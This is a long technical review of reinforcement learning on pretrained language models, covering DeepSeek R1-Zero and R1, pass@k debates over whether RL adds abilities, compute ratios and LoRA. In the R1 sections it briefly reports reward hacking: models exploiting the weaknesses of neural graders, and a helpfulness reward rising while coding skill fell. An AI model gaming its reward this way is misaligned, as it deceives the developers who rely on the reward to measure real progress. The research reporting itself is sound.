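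Pretraining could do harm when there was plenty of Python data. Networks with a million parameters performed better when trained from random weights once they had more than about 100 million characters. Small pretrained networks never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a network of that size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", as if pretraining had set the weights too firmly to adapt. However, they hadn't tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, and they warned that large models might behave differently. The forecasting network, which was 600 times larger, showed no such harm by step 4,096.

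Later work suggests that the value of extra pretraining depends on the task. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), pretraining helped a great deal at first with text from a fictional encyclopedia, but further pretraining soon added little, and adding more encyclopedia text became more worthwhile. For image tasks, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the amount of pretraining data mattered most, followed by model size and then the amount of fine-tuning data.

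### Reinforcement learning from earlier and later checkpoints

None of these transfer experiments used RL, but Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and trained each one for 500 steps of RL on computer-generated arithmetic word problems, rewarding correct answers.

A checkpoint that had seen 34 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of its eventual pretraining, gained 0.4 percentage points on average. One from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, started at just 2.5 per cent accuracy and gained 79.5 points. The starting score was a poor guide to such gains. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs. (In the chess study discussed later, pretraining loss does predict results after RL.)

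How much pretraining a model needs before RL works well depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, RL brought OLMo 2 to 97.5 per cent on simple questions about invented facts, but only to 8.5 per cent on arithmetic problems.

Mao and colleagues also ran RL with random rewards, in which a coin toss decides whether an answer is rewarded. Other researchers had found that this can improve a model, but disagreed about why. Some suspected that the test problems had leaked into the pretraining data, and others pointed to details of the RL method. A third explanation was that an accurate model writes few wrong answers, so few are rewarded by chance.

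To test the third explanation, they compared the checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one that had received 5 billion more tokens of midtraining. Each checkpoint wrote a set of rollouts, the program assigned random rewards, and both checkpoints then trained on exactly the same rollouts and rewards. They repeated each combination 16 times:

| Rollouts written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
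|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts, so rollout quality can't explain the difference. Something in the weights must have made the later checkpoint easier to improve. Results varied widely between runs, so the means are more informative than the best runs. The effect was also unstable in ordinary RL with random rewards, where each checkpoint generated its own rollouts as it trained. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

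Rewards set by coin toss can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. In one test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose, from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best run. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably. Another partial explanation, suggested by Gan and Isola, is that a random change to the weights will often help if most small changes do.

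### Faster learning or a better final result

Pretraining could help a network reach the same result sooner or reach a better one. The forecasting study is the clearest evidence for speed, since training from random weights reached about the same result but took roughly three times as much training. Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining gave a better final result when data was scarce. With a fixed, small amount of Python, networks trained from random weights stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained ones kept improving. With plentiful data, the advantage of pretraining disappeared and, for the smallest networks, reversed.

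The OLMo 2 results are harder to classify because every run stopped after 500 steps, and the earliest checkpoint might have improved with more training. *Neural Thickets* shows how little a pretrained model has to change, but it doesn't show how much a random one could eventually improve. None of these experiments ran RL on a language model from random weights, so the argument that it would fail still rests mainly on calculations of how rarely such a model would earn a reward.

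## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a large gain from a small addition of compute

In January 2025 the AI company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a language model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL). RL raised its score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent and took less than 4 per cent as many GPU-hours as pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account, appeared in Nature that September. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a supplement with training settings and costs.

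### Training without worked examples

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained that base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team suspected that examples of human reasoning would limit the model's exploration, so they skipped SFT and went directly to GRPO.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero received every question in the same short template, which described a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers. The reasoning had to go inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The template contained no advice on how to reason.

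The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against test cases. To score format, it checked that the model had used the tags. The team didn't use neural networks to grade these tasks because they had found that a model learns to exploit such graders' weaknesses during a long RL run. They also left out mathematical proofs, which a program like this can't easily check.

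Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that.

The contest was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for strong high school students. The 77.9 per cent is the average for a single try, and a majority vote over several tries scored 86.7 per cent. The ordinary post-trained version of V3 scored 39.2 per cent. On MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90 to 95 per cent, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent over the whole training run.

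The model's responses also grew steadily longer, up to thousands of tokens, although the reward didn't depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model hardly ever used "wait" early in training but used it often after about 8,000 updates. In one solution it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

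Guo and colleagues describe the lengthening of the model's responses as something it developed by itself, and nobody showed it how to recheck its work. But the developers set the limit on response length, and the preprint attributes a jump in both score and length at update 8,200 to their doubling of that limit.

### What the base model supplied

V3-Base had already seen a lot of reasoning. Its pretraining text included much mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to pick out and reinforce. The starting score fits that account. A model that solved every problem with probability 0.156 would succeed at least once in 93 per cent of groups of 16, so nearly every group would teach it something. (Real problems vary, and some groups would still fail completely.)

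The team first tried RL on two weaker base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Large gains came only with bases of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. The team therefore recommends large models for testing "RL from scratch", by which they mean RL without SFT; all five models had pretrained weights.

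Size can't be the whole explanation, because a small base model can also gain from RL if its pretraining suits the task. The team ran about 10,000 RL updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9 per cent.

That experiment also bears on a suspicion that the test problems, or reasoning copied from other models, had leaked into pretraining. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. After RL, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 18.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. That exam didn't exist when Alibaba trained the base model. For V3, DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question or solution, but it acknowledges that paraphrases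 could have got through.

These results show that RL made the models much more accurate on a single try. The next section considers the separate question of whether it gave them new abilities.

### Why R1 added supervised stages

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at tasks outside its training. DeepSeek built R1, the version meant for users, in four steps:

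1. The team fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of worked examples. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, and the team kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators and V3 then rewrote them in a more conversational style.
2. They ran RL with an additional reward for staying in one language.
3. They went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. The model from step 2 supplied most of the 600,000 reasoning examples, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
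4. They ran 1,700 more updates of RL, and in the last 400 also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

The scores after each step show which kind of training helped with what:

| Score (%) | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (R1) | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 59.1 |
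| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |

A model fine-tuned on only a few thousand examples scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on instruction-following but 19 points lower on AIME. RL on reasoning then recovered most of the AIME loss and left instruction-following almost unchanged. R1-Zero still scored higher on graduate-level science.

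The final step raised the score on open-ended requests by 25 points. The team kept that part of the training short because, in a longer run with the helpfulness grader, the model got worse at programming contests even as the reward kept rising.

Step 3 starts again from V3-Base, so R1-Zero contributed to R1 through training examples rather than weights. Counting only the training applied to R1's own weights would therefore leave out the R1-Zero run, the most expensive part of the project.

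### Reinforcement learning or distillation for a smaller model

DeepSeek also used SFT alone to train six Qwen and Llama models, made by other companies, on the 800,000 examples. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Even the smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

To find out whether RL could do as well, the team ran it for more than 10,000 updates on Qwen2.5-32B and compared the result with the distilled version of the same base:

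| Score (%) | RL on the 32B base | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation probably took less compute as well. The examples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and the team trained on them two or three times. At 6N FLOP per token, that is about 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The RL run generated at least 5.1 million rollouts. If those averaged the same length as R1's examples, RL at 10N FLOP per token took 8.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly four to five times as much as distillation.

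However, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation took little compute because DeepSeek had already trained V3 and R1, and the strongest model has to be trained by other means. DeepSeek likewise concludes that distillation is economical, but that building more capable models may still require stronger base models and more RL.

### The compute ratio

The supplement gives the hardware and hours for R1, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the GPU-hours for the base model. Both price an hour on an H800, a chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, at an assumed rental rate of $2:

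| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating SFT data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

R1-Zero ran on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, so the ratio to pretraining is

$$\frac{512 \times 198}{2{,}664{,}000} = \frac{101{,}376}{2{,}664{,}000} \approx 3.8\%$$

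Khatri and colleagues get 3.75 per cent by rounding the RL run to 100,000 GPU-hours. The figure falls to 3.6 per cent if the base model's compute includes the extension to longer texts. The whole R1 project, made up of R1-Zero, the data and R1 itself, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.3 per cent of the GPU-hours used to train the base model.

The share is smaller when measured in FLOP. V3's pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an outside check based on standard scaling formulas, estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, so DeepSeek's figures are plausible. R1-Zero's RL used a frozen reference copy, which brought its compute to about 10N FLOP per token. That comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.06 per cent of pretraining, for every thousand tokens of average rollout length. If the rollouts averaged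 10,000 tokens, the share was about 0.6 per cent. This formula leaves out the extra compute needed for attention over long texts, so the true share is somewhat higher.

By any of these measures, the added compute was small relative to the 62-point gain on AIME. It was still a big increase in post-training compute for DeepSeek, since R1-Zero used 20 times as many GPU-hours as V3's post-training.

### The $294,000 model

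The January preprint included no costs, but DeepSeek added them in September 2025. The three R1 rows in the table total 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000, and some news outlets reported the $294,000 as the cost of the model.

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported the sum alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman's figure included training the base model, whereas the $294,000 covers only training done after the base model was finished. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* presented the sum as the total cost, stating "All told, training costs amounted to $294,000", and contrasted it with a forecast that building a single model could one day cost $100 billion.

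The supplement's table lists only R1-Zero, the creation of SFT data, and R1. Adding the base model, V3, brings the total to about $5.9 million, 20 times the reported $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure left out V3.

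The phrase "cost to train" is correct if training means only what DeepSeek did to turn V3-Base into R1, but most readers of a headline would take it to mean everything needed to produce the model.

Even $5.9 million covers only the final runs. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its total excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 table likewise omits the preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on a different type of chip. Neither total includes salaries, and the $2 rate is an assumed rental price, which is a poor guide to what DeepSeek paid to buy and run its machines.

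The research left out of these figures could easily have cost more than the final runs. If the $5.9 million of final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's compute spending as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be $26 million to $48 million. The Decoder reports outside estimates for V3 of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Ettinger and colleagues cite V3's $5.576 million as an example of developers reducing training to a single sum. For Olmo 3, they gave the elapsed time instead, including about nine days of post-training in which they ran each stage several times to find good settings.

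### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek soon devoted a larger share of its spending to post-training than it had for R1. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), the company argued that open models were falling behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little compute on post-training. Its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. If cost is proportional to GPU-hours, the equivalent figures were 0.2 per cent for V3 in 2024 and 5.5 per cent for the R1 project.

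DeepSeek used much of the extra compute to train separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, each with large-scale RL from the same base checkpoint. It then used the specialists to generate training examples for the final model, much as it had used R1-Zero for R1. The model trained on these examples was slightly weaker than the specialists, and a further RL stage of thousands of updates removed the difference. For tool-use tasks, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts.

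The 10 per cent excludes the continued pretraining that DeepSeek ran on V3 before post-training, which the company counts separately. This stage used about 946 billion tokens, 6.4 per cent as many as V3's original pretraining, mainly to adapt the model to a way of handling long texts that takes less compute.

DeepSeek has also continued to improve its models through post-training. According to CFi.CN's *DeepSeek V4后训练优化显著 AI高性价比落地提速* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of a broker's note, the official release of V4 Flash in August 2026 performed much better after more post-training, with the same 284 billion parameters. The summary doesn't give the amount of compute used.

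## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select among those the base model has? The pass@k experiments

R1-Zero's 77.9 per cent was a score for single tries. RL can raise such a score by teaching a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it reliably produce answers it used to find only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the base model hundreds or thousands of tries at each problem. In mathematics and programming, the base model usually catches up with its RL-trained version and often overtakes it. However, RL has also taught models to solve problems on which the starting model failed every time.

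### Hundreds of tries at each problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six test sets, ranging from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and questions about images, but these models had some post-training before the RL. The paper won a best paper runner-up award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

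Each model wrote $n$ answers to each problem, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. If $c$ of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers includes at least one correct one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems.

The RL-trained models scored higher for small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

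The team also ran RL itself, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others:

| Qwen2.5-7B on the 821 test problems | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 updates | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 updates | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 updates | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end, first-try accuracy had nearly tripled, but the model solved 43 fewer problems than the base model when given 256 tries at each. Most of that loss came late. At update 150, pass@256 had dropped by less than one percentage point, and three of the five other RL methods tested left it slightly above the base model's. The 450 updates, with 128 problems each, went through the training problems about 29 times. First-try accuracy reached 42.5 per cent on those problems and 28.3 per cent on new ones, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from training too long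 on too few problems.

### What a crossing implies

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.1. After RL, it solves seven of them with probability 0.4 and never solves the other three.

| Problems solved at least once (%) | 1 try | 4 tries | 12 tries | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 34 | 72 | over 99 |
| After RL | 28 | 61 | 70 | 70 |

The RL-trained model does far better with one try per problem, but the base model overtakes it at twelve tries. Here RL has made the model more likely to solve seven problems and unable to solve the other three, and it has made no new problem solvable.

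Crossing curves alone don't prove this, because after RL a model could solve some new problems but fail a larger number that it used to solve. Yue and colleagues therefore compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, an RL-trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved all of those and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

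Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, those solutions were about as probable as the ones the base model produced most readily. They conclude that RL selects among solutions the base model can already produce. They suggest this is because RL learns only from what the model samples, and samples that stray far from the patterns of pretraining are usually nonsense and earn no reward. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's solutions) solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries.

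Later work supports this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model failed before RL and solved after it. Given 64 tries at each, the original model solved all 29. It was already right on 23.5 per cent of single tries, so these problems were not very hard for it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used the differences between a base model and its RL-trained version to replace a few tokens as the base model wrote. This kept most of RL's gain in accuracy, and pass@256 was higher than after RL.

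### Lucky guesses

Given enough tries, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Guessing probably helps the base model more than the RL-trained one, because the base model's answers vary more.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. On the grade-school set, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. For AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could occasionally guess the answer without reasoning. They could judge six of the remaining hard problems, and the base model had a sound solution to five.

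These samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works. So although guessing inflates pass@k in mathematics, it doesn't explain the crossing.

### Were the training runs too short?

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates, 23 times as many as Yue and colleagues' own run, and a longer run gives a model more chances to find something new. NVIDIA tested long runs in its ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the smallest of the six that DeepSeek distilled from R1, for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Training penalized the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy, so whenever progress stalled, the team replaced that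 copy with a recent version of the model to keep the penalty from holding training back. First-try accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and by 54.8 in logic puzzles.

NVIDIA presented ProRL as evidence that longer training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked this with up to 16,384 tries per problem. Several of them had worked on ProRL themselves. They counted the problems that only the RL-trained model solved (gained) and those that only the starting model solved (lost):

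| RL-trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Chance affects these counts, because a model that solves a problem about once in 10,000 tries may solve it in one set of samples and miss it in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why ProRL's losses were about four times its gains. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference between gains and losses is small enough that it could be noise.

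The results varied by task. On one hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised first-try accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent, but both the base model and the ProRL model solved every instance within 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model solved 28 per cent of instances on a single try, compared with the base model's 4 per cent, but with 1,024 tries it solved 30 per cent and the base model solved 40. On three other puzzles, including graph colouring with 20 points, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of tries, so RL did extend the range of problems the model could solve there.

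Training for longer doesn't clearly increase the number of problems gained relative to the number lost. Version 2 gained twelve more problems than version 1 did, but it also lost twelve more. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of updates and that performance sometimes began to fall.

The choice of training problems may matter more than the length of the run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training only on the hardest problems, those with no success in eight tries, raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems tended to lower it. After ordinary RL, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but this is weaker evidence that RL adds abilities. A model with a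 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 60 per cent of the time. Without any training, it would then have a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in another 256 tries.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says that apparently conflicting findings often reflect differences in how well the base model already suits the task. Most of the crossings above are in mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models learned to rate image quality, and the RL-trained versions stayed ahead of their base models at every number of tries. (On unfamiliar kinds of images, though, averaging several of the base model's ratings often did as well as one rating from the RL-trained model.) Cursor's Composer 2, discussed later, also improved its best-of-k scores during RL.

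### Problems that the starting model never solved

The clearest case of RL adding an ability is in *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They wanted a task that pretraining couldn't have covered, so they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles. In one family, the factory has to accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence of colours.

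The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries at each. With no successes in 12,800 tries, its average chance of success per try was very probably below 0.03 per cent.

Ordinary GRPO produced no improvement because every rollout failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. The model began to improve, but progress levelled off after about 100 updates, with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01 per cent. From that point they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1 per cent for about 450 more updates, then rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

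Partial credit worked because it distinguished between failed attempts, but on a harder family of puzzles the model never produced a complete solution even with partial credit. Sun and colleagues also tried training on easier, related puzzles first. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, while puzzles of similar difficulty that treated colours as binary digits didn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond the range of its base.

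In a second experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Training covered one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving container. The model then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none before training. It still failed nearly all problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a path that repeats perfectly.

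### New combinations of old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL creates new skills by combining existing ones. In their task, a model predicts what a function does to a string of letters. For example, if $g$ reversed a string and $f$ repeated it, $f(g(x))$ would turn "abc" into "cbacba". Yuan and colleagues report that models that already know the separate functions can learn such combinations in RL. They count this as a new skill, much as a person who can add and multiply still has to learn to use both in one calculation.

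*Composition-RL* (2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary mathematics. It joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, trained models on the pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 per cent on these chains, compared with 40.3 per cent after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. These are average scores for single tries, so they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the chains with more tries. The smaller model's gain also needn't involve a special skill at combining problems, since a rise from 74 to 89 per cent on each of the three parts would produce it if the parts were independent.

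*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, an ICML study, tests models with many tries per problem. Researchers pretrained a small network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then ran RL, rewarding only correct final answers. The RL-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more tries. Training only on the model's own correct solutions helped at first and then stopped helping.

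*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the order in which a model learns to combine skills. It used Countdown, the number game from the RandOpt experiments, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. RL-trained models also solved games with more numbers than in training and games whose solution trees had unfamiliar shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

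*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that brings the two sides closer together. It proposes that RL makes a model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it complete longer solutions. If a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete all 20 about once in a million tries, so even 16,384 tries would give it less than a 2 per cent chance of solving the problem. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 12 per cent of the time. A pass@k test would show the problem going from unsolvable to solvable, even though RL only made existing skills more reliable.

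### Whether a rare success counts as an ability

A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, it could in principle write any finite text, including the solution to any problem. An untrained network could too, even though it has learned nothing. Saying that a base model can already solve a problem therefore means little without a limit on the number of tries.

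Yue and colleagues accept this and reply that 128 or 1,024 tries are practical. This is reasonable for programming, where a developer can run 1,000 attempts against a set of tests and keep one that passes. When nothing can check the answers, 1,000 attempts that include one right answer are of little use, and raising the success rate from 0.1 to 50 per cent gives users something they didn't have before. That improvement may still be selection, in the sense that the solution came from pretraining.

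On the present evidence, RL with standard methods mostly selects among abilities the base model already has in mathematics and programming, and loses some rare solutions. It can add abilities when a task breaks down into parts the model can already do, or when the reward gives credit for partial progress. The chess study discussed later examines the same question using the probabilities of individual moves.

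### How much of the network changes

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared weights before and after RL for ten models and seven training methods. Only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed. These were spread through almost every part of the network, and runs with different data or methods changed many of the same ones. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that RL left over 70 per cent of weights unchanged, whereas SFT changed most of them. When its researchers repeated the RL and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, over 99.9 per cent of all weights ended within 0.0001 of their final values from the first run. This is a loose test, because RL tends to change each weight very little anyway.

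Rounding may explain why some of the weights are unchanged. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so a change of less than about 0.2 per cent disappears. Even if only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model change, that is still 350 million to 2.1 billion weights.

Much smaller changes can be enough. The LoRA method, used in some of the experiments above, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

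$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor, and the rank is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,192. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that rank 1 matched full training when Llama 3.1 8B learned mathematics through RL. SFT on large datasets needed higher ranks.

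Thinking Machines had expected this because RL provides so little information. A worked example gives the model something to learn at every token, whereas a rollout graded only as right or wrong provides at most about one bit. The experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so it provided at most about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 add-on had three million parameters to store them. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most about 5.3 million bits. Its base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is nearly three million times as much information at Thinking Machines' rough figure of one bit per token.

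This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the weight changes made by full training have nearly full rank, so no pair of thin matrices could reproduce them exactly. Both results can hold if many different weight changes lead to similar behaviour, in which case full training finds a complicated change even though a simpler one, like those LoRA finds, would be enough.

### Compute, weights and ability

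Compute spent, change in weights and change in ability are three separate measures of how much a developer has added to a base model. A small value on one doesn't imply a small value on the others.

LoRA changes the first two by very different amounts. The rank-1 add-on had about 0.04 per cent as many parameters as the model, but every token still had to pass through the whole network. LoRA cuts the training part of RL from $6N$ to slightly more than $4N$ FLOP per token but leaves the $2N$ for generation unchanged, so the total falls by only about a quarter. In *Tina*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by RL with LoRA matched models trained by full-parameter RL at a tiny fraction of their compute cost. Most of that saving must have come from something other than LoRA, such as shorter training.

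In the Manufactoria experiments, large amounts of training compute sometimes produced little measurable ability. The 450 updates before the breakthrough took about 346,000 rollouts, at 768 per update, and at the end of them the model still failed more than 99 per cent of the time. On the harder puzzles, training produced no complete solutions.

Measured ability also depends on how many answers the test allows. ProRL's training on graph colouring raised accuracy by 84 percentage points when only the model's first answer counted, but made no difference when the model had 2,048 attempts and needed only one correct answer.

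## OpenAI's o-series and Grok 4: more reinforcement learning from one model to the next

DeepSeek and the Allen Institute published enough detail for outsiders to calculate how much RL they added to a base model. OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the Grok models, mostly published comparisons between their own models, such as a new model using ten times the RL compute of the last one. These show how fast RL compute grew in 2024 and 2025, but not how large it was relative to pretraining compute. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, used some of these comparisons to argue that the growth would soon become too expensive to continue.

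### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1. The company said it had added "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" (OpenAI, 2025). Inference-time reasoning here refers to the compute a finished model uses to think about a question.

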